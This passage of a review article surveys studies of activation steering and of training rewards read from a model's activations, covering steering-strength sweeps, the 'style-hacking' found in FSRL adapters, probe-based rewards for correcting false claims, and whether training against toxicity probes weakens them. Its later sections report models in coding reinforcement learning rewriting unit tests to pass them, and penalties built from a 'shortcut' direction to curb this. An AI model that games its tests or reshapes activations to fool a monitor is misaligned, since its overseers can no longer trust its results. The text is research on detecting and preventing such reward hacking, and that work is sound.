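Even where the concept score has a peak, the text has already degraded at that strength. SmolLM3's concept score peaks at a strength of 1.5, where quality has fallen from 1.71 to 0.30. Qwen2.5's peaks at 0.97 at a strength of 2, where quality is 0.47. A controller that maximised only the judge's concept score would therefore settle on a strength that produces mostly broken text, even though its reward did not come from activations.

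On Pythia the concept score is still rising at the largest strength, where the fluency score is 0.03 out of 2. Castillo and colleagues explain that the judge detects concept-related content in output that is no longer coherent language. Taimeskhanov and colleagues derived a limit in which very strong steering makes the output depend only on the vector, which may explain why the models differ. The judge would keep detecting the concept if the tokens that the vector favours are concept words, but not if they are punctuation or fragments. Nobody has tested that explanation on these runs.

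These scores are rough. Three people rated 150 of the replies, and their fluency scores matched the judge's exactly 42 per cent of the time. When they differed, it was usually because the judge gave 1 where a person gave 2. The lowest scores look more reliable, since no person gave a 2 to any of the nine replies that the judge scored 0.

The columns also differ in how soon the damage starts. At a strength of 0.4, Qwen2.5 has lost no quality and Pythia has lost more than four fifths, though the unit is defined the same way for both. The definition also changes across papers. Morise (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, used coefficients up to 300 on Gemma-2-9B-IT and warns that they are not comparable with his coefficients on Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, because the two sparse autoencoders scale activations differently. A strength limit that is safe for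 one model may therefore be useless or far too loose for another.

Morise found the same pattern with vectors built from SAE features. He asked Llama for one question about a topic and used steering alone to set the type of question, such as one about causes, evidence or alternatives. On 200 test topics, the share of questions of the intended type rose with α for all seven types and reached more than 0.9 for four of them. The score for fluency and correct form fell at large α, earliest for questions about causes and about evidence.

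### Longer replies and lost abilities

Coherence ratings of single replies miss some of the damage. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B system prompts that told them to be dishonest or dismissive, then steered them back towards honesty or compassion. Their simplest method adds the same vector at every token, with coefficients from 1 to 5. The vector is the direction of a logistic-regression probe, and a coefficient of 1 moves an activation by the average gap between the good and bad examples.

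At its best setting, a coefficient of 2 at layer 29, this method raised Llama's compassion score from 25 to 78 and barely changed coherence, which was 87 with steering and 88 without. At coefficients of 4 and above, the average reply grew from about 360 tokens to about 1,000. The experiment capped replies at 1,024 tokens, so many of these probably did not end on their own. However, length is not a dependable sign of trouble, because Llama's replies kept a stable length under honesty steering and Qwen's did not grow under either vector.

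The same vectors also reduced performance on tasks unrelated to honesty or compassion. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, unsteered Llama scored 82.2 per cent. At the best settings, uniform steering lowered this score by about 13 points for honesty and 7 for compassion. Stronger compassion steering lowered it to less than 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing among four options.

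A third vector steers Llama away from toxic language. At a coefficient of 3, the model's replies scored 85.0 for non-toxicity, up from 19.6, and 90.5 for coherence. On AlpacaEval, which compares answers to general instructions with those of the unsteered model, the steered model won only 6 per cent of comparisons at the same coefficient, and 1 per cent at a coefficient of 4. The researchers steered layer 26 for the toxicity and coherence scores and layer 29 for AlpacaEval, so the two sets of results don't come from exactly the same intervention. They still suggest that a controller could keep an assistant's replies fluent while the assistant loses the ability to answer the customer's question.

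Damage can also build up over a conversation, so a sweep that tests only single replies can miss it. Herbster and colleagues ran the steered model through ten-turn conversations with a simulated user in distress, using the compassion coefficient of 2 that had worked for single replies. The share of repeated four-word sequences within a reply rose from about 4 per cent to about 18 per cent by the ninth turn, and coherence declined.

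### A judge's score and a probe's reading

The judges in these experiments read text, and their trait scores usually peak and then fall as the steering strength α grows. The raw score of a probe at the steered layer can keep rising over the same range. If both hold for the same replies, increasing α past the peak raises the reward from the probe while the judges score the replies lower.

Herbster and colleagues come closest to showing both. For each coefficient, they measured how far the steered activations lay along the probe's direction, in standard deviations, over the first 50 tokens of the reply. Under uniform steering, this distance grew with the coefficient on both models, and on Qwen it reached about 50 standard deviations for honesty and 100 for compassion. A linear probe's raw score is the same quantity up to scale and offset, so the probe would have scored the compassion-steered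 activations far higher than any real example of compassion. The judge's coherence score for Qwen collapsed at high coefficients.

However, they graph the distance with reply length and cross-entropy, and graph the judge's scores separately, in sweeps over layers. None of the five studies plots a probe's reading and a judge's rating of the same replies against strength. The claim that the probe's score keeps rising after the judge's trait score starts to fall is therefore an inference. It is a safe inference for a linear probe at the layer that receives the vector, because the rise follows from arithmetic and several sweeps show the fall. These sweeps include no measurements from a probe at a later layer.

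They also offer none for a probe on a frozen copy of the model. The probe's score might fall when the text breaks down, as the concept score did on SmolLM3, or stay high for a string of polite words, as the concept score did on Pythia.

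## What happens when the steering is learned

A person running a sweep picks each steering strength and can discard settings that ruin the text, but a learned policy keeps whatever settings improve its training score. In five studies of learned steering, the training signal came from preference data, checkable answers, a text classifier, a stronger model's token probabilities, or the measured movement of a robot arm. None used an activation reward, so they provide evidence only about learned steering, not about rewards read from activations.

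### A preference loss that fell while the text broke down

Ferrao and colleagues trained FSRL adapters for two open Google models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Gemma-2-9B-it, which have about 2 billion and 9 billion parameters. The adapter works at layer 12. If f is the list of feature values that the SAE finds in the activation h, and v is the adapter's list of changes to them, the steered activation is

h′ = h + W_dec(ReLU(f + v) − f)

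The adapter can turn a feature off, but the ReLU keeps the feature from going below zero. The formula sets no limit on how far the adapter can turn a feature up.

The preference pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset, and the loss is called SimPO (Simple Preference Optimization):

L = −log σ(β(ℓ_w − ℓ_r) − γ)

Here ℓ_w and ℓ_r are the average log-probabilities per token that the steered model gives to the preferred and the rejected response. With this experiment's values, β = 10 and γ = 5, the loss is about 5 when the two averages are equal. It becomes small only when ℓ_w exceeds ℓ_r by well over half a nat per token. SimPO has no KL penalty. The researchers added a penalty on the total size of the numbers in v, which restrains the steering but doesn't measure its effect on the text.

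The loss depends only on the gap between the two averages, so it can fall even if both responses become much less likely.

| | Preferred response, ℓ_w | Rejected response, ℓ_r | Gap | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | −1.0 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 6.00 |
| Preferred response becomes likelier | −0.8 | −1.1 | 0.3 | 2.13 |
| Both become much less likely | −3.0 | −3.3 | 0.3 | 2.13 |

The preferred response has a perplexity of about 2 in the middle row and 20 in the bottom row, but the loss is the same in both. The published results include the loss but not the two averages, so they don't show how far FSRL moved in this direction. FSRL's training doesn't sample replies, so nonsense in the model's replies has no direct effect on the loss.

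The table below gives the main results. GSM8K is a set of grade-school maths problems. The AlpacaEval figure is the percentage of instructions, corrected for length, on which a judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, preferred the model's answer to a reference answer. TruthfulQA tests whether a model favours true answers over common misconceptions.

| Model | Preference loss | GSM8K | AlpacaEval | TruthfulQA | MMLU |
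|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2B, unsteered | 6.99 | 53.45 | 8.48 | 55.77 | 30.11 |
| 2B, FSRL | 2.58 | 7.05 | 0.98 | 56.10 | 41.95 |
| 2B, FSRL without style features | 3.90 | 1.97 | 2.93 | 60.13 | 42.34 |
| 2B, full fine-tuning | 2.19 | 4.40 | – | 61.35 | 50.28 |
| 9B, unsteered | 6.09 | 75.73 | 34.71 | 61.02 | 33.86 |
| 9B, FSRL | 2.46 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 62.08 | 43.69 |
| 9B, FSRL without style features | 2.62 | 18.57 | 5.57 | 62.80 | 40.49 |
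| 9B, full fine-tuning | 2.74 | 77.78 | – | 59.4 | 58.24 |

At 9B, FSRL reached a lower preference loss than full fine-tuning, but the steered model solved none of the maths problems and its win rate fell from 34.71 per cent to 0.20 per cent. In one of the printed samples, whose feature numbers match the 2B adapter, the steered model was asked for actors who began on Broadway. It opened with "Here'sanextensivelist" and continued without spaces, with stray bold markers and East Asian characters among the names.

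TruthfulQA scores rose slightly at both sizes. This version of the test measures the probability a model assigns to supplied true answers, so a model can score well even if it can't write a sentence.

### How much of the damage style features explain

To find out which features the adapter relied on, Ferrao and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek V3, sort the SAE features by their text descriptions. "Style" features covered punctuation, spacing, lists, code layout, length and repetition, while "alignment" features covered ethics, honesty, flattery, refusals and similar concepts. On samples of 300 descriptions, the model's labels matched a person's 84 to 90 per cent of the time.

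Among active features, steering raised the share of style features by 155 per cent at 2B and 256 per cent at 9B, and lowered the share of alignment features by 44 and 54 per cent. To see which changes lowered the loss, the researchers set the adapter's output to zero for one group of features at a time. At 2B, removing the style changes raised the loss from 2.58 to 5.12, while removing the alignment changes raised it only to 2.63. The gap was smaller at 9B, where the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21 without the style changes and to 2.67 without the alignment changes.

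They call this "style-hacking" and treat it as a form of reward hacking, because the adapter lowers the loss by changing presentation rather than content. The finding convincingly explains how the loss fell. To test whether it also explains the broken text, they trained new adapters that couldn't change style features.

At 9B the new adapter reached nearly the same loss, 2.62, and recovered some quality. Its GSM8K score was 18.57, about a quarter of the unsteered score, and its win rate was 5.57 per cent, about a sixth of the unsteered rate. Most of the damage remained even though the adapter could not use the features blamed for it. At 2B the GSM8K score fell further, from 7.05 to 1.97. The researchers attribute this to the smaller model depending more on the same features, which make up about half of its total feature activation, compared with 16 to 21 per cent at 9B. Blocking them left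 the adapter with features that controlled the text less well.

The samples without style features have normal spacing and mostly grammatical phrases, but the writing is florid and sometimes wrong. One answer about 1920s music credits Duke Ellington with a "Rhapsody in C-&-F".

### Whether excessive strength was the cause

Ferrao and colleagues suggest that, without a KL penalty, the adapter drives style-related features to extreme magnitudes, which overwrites the meaning of the text. This explanation fits the steering formula, which does not limit amplification. The output also resembles the broken text that sweeps of steering strength produce at the high end. In preliminary runs, a lower learning rate did not make the text noticeably more coherent.

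This explanation is a hypothesis. The paper doesn't report the KL divergence between the steered and unsteered models. It lists the five strongest features for each of three sample prompts, with values from 0.22 to 0.51, but not the values those features reach in ordinary text, so a reader can't tell whether 0.51 is extreme. The penalty on v also discourages large values, although its weight for the 9B model was a tenth of that for the 2B model.

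An earlier 2B adapter shows that a model can reach a low preference loss without losing most of its maths ability. Its loss was 2.60, almost the same as the final adapter's 2.58, but it scored 44.05 on GSM8K, compared with the final adapter's 7.05. It used a different SAE, allowed steered features to go below zero, and changed about 360 features per token instead of 95. Because the two adapters differ in all three ways, the result doesn't show which difference protected the maths score. There is also no reported AlpacaEval result for the earlier adapter, so its ordinary replies may have been just as poor.

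The objective, the data or the training settings can ruin the 2B model's arithmetic even without steering. Full fine-tuning with the same loss and data reduced its GSM8K score to 4.40, lower than FSRL's. The fully fine-tuned 9B model kept its maths ability, but SimPO's developers trained it with their own settings, so either steering or those settings could explain the difference from FSRL.

A direct test would keep the loss and data the same and cap each feature at the highest value it reaches in ordinary text. The nearest available experiment fixes the strength but also changes the reward. In *Control Reinforcement Learning*, Cho, Wu and Koshiyama (2026) trained a small network that reads the residual stream at one layer and picks one of about 16,000 SAE features to amplify at each token. Every choice uses the same strength, an average of activation sizes over training questions that the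 model answered correctly. The network can choose only from a small starting set and the features that have already been active in the reply.

They trained this network with PPO (proximal policy optimization), a policy-gradient method that limits how much one update can change the probability of each choice. The reward depends on the model's output. For example, it is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. For HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, a text classifier gives a reward of 1 if the model refuses. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B-it. BBQ measures social bias, and its ambiguous questions don't give enough information to choose a person as the answer.

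| Test | Unsteered | Learned choice of feature | A simpler alternative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 54.62 | 55.65 | – |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | 60.17 | 65.86 | 59.94 (always amplify the most active feature) |
| HarmBench refusals | 41.46 | 49.12 | 48.03 (always amplify the most active feature) |
| MMLU, single run | 51.5 | 55.55 | 55.19 (no steering, only the letters A to D allowed) |

Training produced a clear gain over the simpler alternative only on BBQ. Almost all of the MMLU gain came from fixing the answer format, since the unsteered model often replied with an asterisk or a blank space instead of a letter. The same formatting problem may explain part of FSRL's apparent improvement on MMLU, because Ferrao and colleagues measured only 30.11 for the same unsteered model. On HarmBench, the classifier that supplied the reward also graded the final test, as Cho and colleagues acknowledge,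 so the gain partly reflects optimisation against that classifier. The unsteered HarmBench score had a standard deviation of 9.05 points across runs, larger than the gain.

These results are task scores and don't include a fluency rating. The HarmBench replies were only 32 tokens long, too short to show much about whether longer text stays coherent. GSM8K is a better indirect check because the model can write up to 1,024 tokens and needs usable reasoning to reach the right number. FSRL lost 46 points on that test with the same 2B model, while this method gained one. The fixed strength may have helped, but the policy also changed only one feature per token instead of about 95, and it was rewarded for correct maths answers.

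Even at a fixed strength, steering caused losses outside the rewarded task. A policy trained on MMLU, where each reply is a single token, lowered the GSM8K score by 10.31 points. The size of that loss is uncertain, because the unsteered score in the comparison was about 41, below the 54.62 in the main results. On Llama-3.1-8B, training the model to refuse fewer harmless requests made it refuse more, and its score fell by 1.90 points.

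Cho and colleagues also used three rules to vary the steering strength from token to token after training. The GSM8K score fell from 55.65 to between 40.33 and 41.47, below the unsteered score. The policy had learned which features to choose at one strength, and the same choices worked badly at others.

Varying the strength can help if training includes it. Cai, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer, Steering to See*, trained steering vectors to imitate a stronger model. When they added a fixed vector near the end of the network, it worked poorly. They then let the strength depend on the activation:

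h′ = h + b · σ(a·h)

where a and b are learned vectors and σ here stands for a gating function whose output ranged from 0 to 1. Performance improved at all four late layers that they tested. A version with the same number of trainable values but a constant strength did not produce this improvement. Their objective was to match the stronger model's token probabilities, so steering that made the text incoherent would have raised the training loss.

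### Rewards that require a correct answer

The FSRL loss does not evaluate the model's own replies. *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, by contrast, uses a reward from a program that checks the final answer to a maths problem. The model must write a solution, and babble gets no reward unless it happens to contain the right answer.

The study trained steering vectors for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each vector is the same for every input and token, and training determines its length and therefore the steering strength. Earlier work had shown that one vector in every layer can match full fine-tuning. This study instead trained a vector in one layer at a time, with sixteen sampled solutions per problem, and tested the models on six maths benchmarks. Most single-layer vectors improved average accuracy, but none matched the set of vectors across all layers when the model sampled its answers.

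In Qwen's last layer, a single vector closed more than half of the gap between the original model and the fully trained one. No later layer processes that vector, so it can only make some tokens more likely than others. It most increased the probability of "To" as the first word of the solution. Adding "To" to the end of each prompt, without the vector, raised accuracy by 10 to 11 points, about three quarters of the vector's gain. For Llama, the favoured word was "Step", and the vector's benefit was smaller.

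As with FSRL's style features and the MMLU answer letters, training raised the score by changing the form of the reply. Here the change also led to more correct answers, so it was not reward hacking. The word "To" presumably starts the model on a worked solution. The same kind of optimisation could teach a politeness controller to open every reply with "Thank you", and those replies could count as successes if the reward did not also account for the missing refund date.

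The learned vectors had some drawbacks. When Llama always chose its most probable token, adding the word "Step" to the prompt worked better than the last-layer vector. The researchers think this is probably because the vector cannot act on the first word alone and also disturbs the later steps. Vectors trained in one model could also harm a closely related model. Vectors from Qwen2.5-Math-7B lowered the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by about a third as much as that model's own vectors raised it. The paper measures quality by accuracy, which is good evidence against complete collapse but weak evidence that the reasoning reads well.

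Cai and colleagues reached a similar result indirectly. They first trained the weights of a teacher model by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Then they froze the original model and used distillation, fitting one vector per selected layer so that the original model's token probabilities matched the teacher's. They did not train the vectors on the reward itself. The vectors recovered more than 85 per cent of the teacher's gain on most tasks, across maths, science, code and instruction following.

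The recovery depended on how closely the teacher resembled the original model. With teachers that had not come from reinforcement learning, performance dropped substantially, and some runs collapsed. A fixed vector makes the same correction at every token, but a more distant teacher requires corrections that vary with context. This failure therefore comes from the vector's limited flexibility rather than from reward hacking.

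### A reward for both the steering and the task

A designer might try to prevent damage by rewarding both the steering effect and success at the task. Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) tried this with robots in *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*. They used OpenVLA, a vision-language-action model that takes in camera images and an instruction and outputs movements as tokens. It has 7 billion parameters and contains a Llama 2 language model. They tried to make the robot's arm move higher or faster while still completing its task.

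They chose ten neurons in the feed-forward layers whose contributions favoured words such as "up" and "forward". Each neuron adds its own fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Steering replaces that activation with a chosen number, which acts as the steering strength. One controller adjusts this number with a standard feedback rule, called PID, based on the difference between the target height or speed and the measured one. Another uses PPO to learn ten separate numbers at every step, with the reward

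r_t = r_steer(t) + λ · r_task

where r_steer is the arm's current height or speed, r_task records whether the robot completed the task, and λ sets the balance. Training starts from the PID controller's signals, a "warm start".

The researchers tested the controllers on four groups of simulated tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The table below gives averages for speed steering, calculated from their results for each group. The middle column shows how far the arm's speed exceeded 20 cm/s during fast movement.

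| Steering | Average speed (cm/s) | Excess over 20 cm/s | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 3.0 | 71.4% |
| Fixed strength of 20 | 12.3 | 4.2 | 1.9% |
| PID controller | 14.3 | 3.0 | 72.5% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 3.0 | 76.1% |
| Learned controller, no warm start | 14.3 | 3.0 | 71.0% |

Steering at a fixed strength made fast movements faster, but the arm almost never succeeded at its task. The learned controller raised the success rate above the unsteered level, but the arm moved no faster than it did without steering. Average height was also unchanged by the learned controller, at 0.79 metres, while the success rate rose from 71.4 to 73.9 per cent. On these tasks, the joint reward protected performance largely because the controller lost the steering effect.

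The weights in the reward may explain this. The researchers tried values of λ from 100 to 1,000 for height steering, so one completed task adds at least 100 points. Keeping the arm 10 centimetres higher for all 900 steps would add 90, before any discounting of later rewards, so a controller gains little by risking failure for extra height. Babu and colleagues present this as the intended compromise, and describe how their controller lowers the arm to place a cup in a microwave, where fixed steering had made the arm hit the top.

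The compromise worked better on another set of simulated tasks, based on BridgeData V2, where the learned controller raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 cm/s and the success rate from 40 to 48.9 per cent. A joint reward can therefore increase both, but a high success rate alone doesn't show that the steering worked.

The importance of the warm start is less clear than the paper's main text suggests. In that text, Babu and colleagues report that without the warm start, success fell from 75 to 65 per cent and the measure of excess speed fell from 2.48 to 2.28. Their detailed results average out to a smaller drop in success, from 76.1 to 71.0 per cent, with no loss of speed. Based on the detailed results, a controller that started from random settings performed about as well as no steering.

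### What remains untested with a probe

The politeness controller takes its reward from a probe, so none of these five studies tests it directly. Some of their measurements are still relevant to how it might behave.

Ferrao and colleagues trained probes on the same preference data to help choose a layer for the adapter. At layer 12, the best of the four they tried, a logistic regression distinguished preferred responses from rejected ones with 54.75 per cent accuracy, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. They didn't use the probe as a reward. It would have been a very poor measure of preference, but the adapter could still have raised the probe's score by adding the probe's direction to the activations.

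*Small Vectors, Big Effects* measures how an added vector changes activations at later layers, where a probe might be placed. One layer later in Qwen, the change pointed in nearly the same direction for every token, with a cosine similarity to the average change of at least 0.8 (1 means identical directions). The similarity fell in later layers but stayed above 0.3, so a later probe could still respond to a shift that all replies share. However, the change soon became almost perpendicular to the steering vectors trained at those layers, so a probe that resembled one of those vectors would register little of it. The vectors in this test were trained on a maths reward, whereas training on the probe's own reward would favour whatever part of the shift the probe could detect.

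A policy may also have several directions that produce similar behaviour. Cai and colleagues trained successive sets of vectors for science questions on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, requiring each new vector to be perpendicular to the earlier ones in the same layer. The first set scored 67.5 per cent and the eighth 62.0. But *Small Vectors, Big Effects* found that perpendicular replacements at two of Qwen's layers did not match the originals. Where such alternatives exist, an activation reward would favour the ones the probe scores highest, even if the replies were no better.

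## What happens when training rewards come from activations

Four studies use a reward or penalty computed from activations to train a language model's own weights, without a learned steering policy.

### A reward for correcting false claims

Reinforcement Learning from Feature Rewards (RLFR), a method from Prasad and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire, takes its reward from a frozen copy of Gemma-3-12B-IT. To get labels for the probes, they had Gemini 2.5 Pro use web search to check about five million claims in the model's answers to factual questions. Gemini found support for 65 per cent, marked 23 per cent as unsupported and could not verify the rest either way. The average answer had about 15 unsupported claims.

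The researchers trained four probes on these labels. One finds where each claim begins and ends, and another estimates the probability that the claim is false. When that probability reaches 0.7, the model must maintain, retract or correct the claim in a fresh context. The other two are reward probes. One estimates whether a correction fixes the error without adding a new one, and the other estimates whether a retraction withdraws the right claim.

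The basic reward is a product of legibility, relevance and the probe's score. The frozen model judges legibility and relevance from the text, as yes or no. The detailed rules are:

- An illegible, badly formatted or overlong reply earns −0.2.
- A vague reply earns 0, as does one that mentions the correction exercise or does something other than what it announced.
- A correction that passes these checks earns the probe's score, limited to between 0.1 and 0.95. If the replacement is not specific enough, it can earn at most 0.65.
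- A retraction that passes earns the probe's score minus an adjustment λ, limited to the same range and then multiplied by 0.65.

With a probe score of 0.8 and λ at 0.1, a specific correction receives a reward of 0.8, while a retraction receives 0.455 because retracting a claim is easier than correcting it. Each training step adds 0.2(r̂ − 0.4) to λ, where r̂ is the current share of retractions, so the reward for retractions falls whenever their share exceeds 40 per cent.

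Early results show why training needed this. By step 60, the model properly retracted about half of the false claims that the monitor flagged, up from 13 per cent, but it fixed fewer than 3 per cent, down from 4 per cent. By step 96, proper retractions had fallen to 21 per cent and fixes had risen to 10 per cent.

Training ran for 360 steps with a small KL penalty. Every 192 steps, the researchers replaced the penalty's reference model with the current model, so the penalty did not require the final model to stay close to the original.

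### Where the reduction in false claims came from

RLFR reduced false claims by 58 per cent, but this figure is for the trained model and its probes working together. The probes continue to monitor the finished model as it answers questions. For each flagged claim, the model writes 32 candidate replies, the probes help to choose one, and the system inserts it into the answer before the model continues. The table shows averages over three random seeds, calculated from the detailed results.

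| | Unsupported claims per answer | Total reduction |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 17.5 | – |
| Trained model, nothing inserted | 15.8 | 10% |
| Trained model, with replies inserted | 9.6 | 45% |
| The same, after crediting claims it fixed or retracted and counting true claims it wrongly changed | 7.4 | 58% |

Ten points came from the trained model making fewer false claims to begin with. This was a side effect, because the reward was based only on corrections and retractions. Another 35 points came from the inserted replies, which led the model to make fewer errors in the rest of the answer. The last 13 came from the corrections and retractions themselves.

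Inserting replies helps even without training. Prasad and colleagues report that it gave the original model a 24.9 per cent reduction, or about 31 per cent in total with the same monitoring. That test used one candidate reply per claim. The trained model still reached about 57 per cent with one candidate, so training explains most of the difference. Ordinary fine-tuning on the labelled corrections and retractions reached 39 per cent in a single run.

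The text did not break down as FSRL's did. The trained model made as many claims per answer as the original, and Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9 per cent of 999 comparisons. Scores on nine of ten standard benchmarks changed by at most one point, while MMLU fell by two. However, about 3 per cent of the answers with inserted replies went wrong. In one, the model wrongly said it had never heard of the legal case in the question, then alternated between describing the case and retracting what it had written. The model had not been trained on answers with inserted replies, which may explain these failures.

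The reward also had an unwanted effect on how the model treated true claims that the monitor wrongly flagged. The original model left these claims alone in 29 to 44 per cent of cases, but the trained model almost never did. The published rules give no reward for maintaining a claim, while a legible, specific correction earns at least 0.1 however low its probe score. Only about one true claim per answer was wrongly flagged, and the 58 per cent figure already includes the resulting harm.

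Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and graded the final answers, so the probes could have learned Gemini's mistakes without the evaluation detecting them. The researchers reduced this risk by checking more than 500 examples by hand.

### Whether the probes still worked after training

The monitoring probe detected about 61 per cent of false claims when reading the trained model's activations, compared with 62 per cent on the original model. About 88 per cent of the claims it flagged were false. This result is encouraging, but the test was not hard, because this probe's score was never part of the reward.

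In a harder test of the probes that supplied the reward, Prasad and colleagues used them to choose among 32 candidate replies twice, first with the frozen copy's activations and then with the trained model's. Both times, the model fixed or properly retracted about 55 per cent of the false claims that the monitor had caught. Training against the frozen copy had not made the probes noticeably worse at ranking replies from the trained model's activations.

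One possible reason is that the model hadn't changed much. Its average KL divergence from the original was below 0.02 nats per token. The researchers accept that further optimisation might change the result.

For this task, the probes on the model's activations also gave a better reward than the model's own written grades, which were based only on text. The original model wrote 256 candidate replies to each flagged claim, and the researchers chose among them using either the probes or the model's grades from 1 to 10. Choosing with the probes resolved about 34 per cent of the false claims, compared with about 22 per cent for the grades. In an earlier version of the project, training on the written grades made the model produce more false claims.

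### Training against a toxicity probe

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) compared two ways of using a probe in training. They asked a version of Gemma-3-1B without safety training to respond to toxic online comments. Their probe was a logistic regression on the average activation at layer 20.

For the first method, the original model wrote five replies to each of 10,000 comments. For each comment, the researchers paired the replies that the probe scored as least and most toxic. They trained the model on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one. All the probe scores came from the original model before training began, so this method is a frozen-copy design.

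The second method used a live reading. The model learned to predict the toxic comments themselves, with the loss

L = L_text + λ · p(h)

where L_text is the usual prediction loss, p(h) is the probe's toxicity score for the model's current activations, and λ is the penalty's weight. The comments are fixed text, so the model could lower the penalty only by changing its activations. Any improvement in the replies it later wrote would be a side effect.

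After training, the researchers measured toxicity with a separate text classifier on 100 comments. They measured detectability by AUC, the probability that a probe scores a random toxic example above a random non-toxic one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. "Held-out" probes were not used in training, and "new" probes were ones they fitted to the model afterwards.

| Training method | Toxic replies per 100 | AUC, training probes | AUC, held-out probes | AUC, new probes |
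|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, text classifier chooses pairs | 11 | – | 0.866 | 0.770 |
| DPO, one probe chooses pairs | 14 | 0.977 | 0.938 | 0.926 |
| DPO, ten probes choose pairs | 15 | 0.987 | 0.994 | 0.992 |
| Predicting comments, no penalty | 38 | 0.974 | 0.957 | 0.958 |
| Predicting comments, one-probe penalty | 35 | 0.942 | 0.947 | 0.973 |
| Predicting comments, ten-probe penalty | 35 | 0.958 | 0.943 | 0.957 |

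The original model gave 22 or 23 toxic replies per 100. DPO with probe-chosen pairs reduced that number and left toxicity easy to detect. DPO with the text classifier reduced detectability the most, even though it used no probe in training. A drop in a probe's accuracy therefore doesn't prove that a model has learned to evade the probe. Training without a probe can also reorganise activations.

Wehner and Fritz suggest that DPO with probe-chosen pairs preserves the relevant features because the model needs them to separate preferred from rejected replies. The training probe may have kept working simply because the replies were scored in advance, but that doesn't explain why the text classifier's pairs did more damage.

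The live penalty had little effect on behaviour. It prevented only three toxic replies in 100, and in a separate comparison, penalty weights up to a thousand times larger did not consistently improve the result. The training probe's AUC fell from 0.974 to 0.942, while new probes did as well as before. The researchers think that training lowered all the toxicity scores but mostly kept their order, so resetting the probe's threshold would restore much of its accuracy.

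All these figures come from one seed and a small model, and a difference of three replies in 100 could easily be due to chance. Toxicity is also visible in text, so the study provides little evidence about properties that only activations might reveal.

### Discounting the reward for shortcuts

In *From Rebound to Remedy*, Wu and Tang (2026) used activations to correct a reward that a model could cheat. They trained two small models, Phi-4-mini and Llama-3.2-3B, on LeetCode programming exercises. A reply earned 0.5 points if its code compiled and 3 more if it passed the tests. The models could rewrite the tests, although the prompt never suggested it.

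Both models went through the same three phases. In about the first ten steps, they rewrote the tests in many replies but failed even the new versions. They then tried to solve the problems honestly, and after about step 25 they returned to rewriting tests, this time successfully. When the researchers let fewer correct solutions count towards each update, the honest phase was shorter. This suggests that the models went back to cheating because honest solutions received too little reward.

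Wu and Tang built a "shortcut" direction to detect cheating. They took 60 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming, in which one sentence described gaming a measure and the other described doing the job properly, and averaged the difference in activations between the two. During training, replies that cheated scored higher along this direction than replies that didn't, with an AUC of 0.97. Control directions such as formality had AUCs of 0.51 to 0.57.

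Their method, Advantage Modification, reduces a reply's reward when its shortcut score is above the average for its group. With s as the score, it calculates

z = (s − average s) / max(standard deviation of s, 0.1)

and then, for replies with z above zero, applies one of two penalties:

subtracting: r′ = r − αz

multiplying: r′ = r · (1 − α·σ(z))

The training algorithm, GRPO, computes advantages from r′. The scores come from the live activations of the model being trained. In the paper's formal description, these activations are read at the last token of the prompt, which would give every reply to that prompt the same score and so no penalty. But the reported differences between replies imply that the reading includes the reply.

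A worked example shows how much the form of the penalty and the value of α matter.

| Reply | Original reward | Subtracting, α = 2 | Multiplying, α = 1 | Multiplying, α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful cheat, z = 1 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | −1.62 |
| Honest failure that compiles, z below 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Correct solution, z = 0.2 | 3.5 | 3.1 | 1.58 | −0.35 |

Cheating becomes worse than an honest failure only in the last column. This fits the results for Phi, where raising α from 1 to 2 in the multiplying version cut the cheating rate from 84.0 to 24.9 per cent. Setting α to 2 is also severe, because it turns any positive reward negative once z is above zero, even for a correct solution.

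Wu and Tang compared this with steering during generation. While the model wrote its training replies, they removed the positive part of the shortcut direction from its activations. They used a fixed rule for this and left the reward for cheating unchanged. They also tested a penalty from a text judge, Claude Haiku 4.5. In the table, "cheating" is the percentage of test problems on which the model rewrote the tests, and "solved" is the percentage it solved when it could not rewrite them.

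| Training | Phi: cheating | Phi: solved | Llama: cheating | Llama: solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 99.9 | 1.2 | 78.9 | 1.9 |
| Steering during generation | 72.3 | 6.1 | 53.4 | 3.0 |
| Penalty from a text judge | 31.6 | 8.1 | 23.6 | 4.3 |
| Advantage Modification, subtracting | 64.8 | 4.2 | 47.8 | 3.0 |
| Advantage Modification, multiplying | 24.9 | 12.0 | 15.1 | 5.1 |
| No access to the tests in training | 2.5 | 15.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 |

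The multiplying version did best on both models. Wu and Tang argue that it beat steering because it changes the training signal, while a model can learn to work around a direction that researchers block only during generation. But the subtracting version also changes the training signal, and it was only slightly better than steering at reducing cheating and no better at preserving the ability to solve problems. The size of the penalty seems to matter at least as much as where it is applied. The text judge, which doesn't use activations, also came fairly close to the best result.

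Because z compares replies within a group, the penalty weakens when cheating is common. If every reply in a group cheats, those with below-average shortcut scores keep their full reward, so training favours cheating that the direction detects less well. To check that the direction is stable, Wu and Tang rebuilt it from models after reinforcement learning, with and without access to the tests, and it pointed almost the same way as before. Neither model had trained under the penalty, so the check doesn't show whether the direction stays stable when the penalty is applied.

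### Penalising flagged replies or leaving them out

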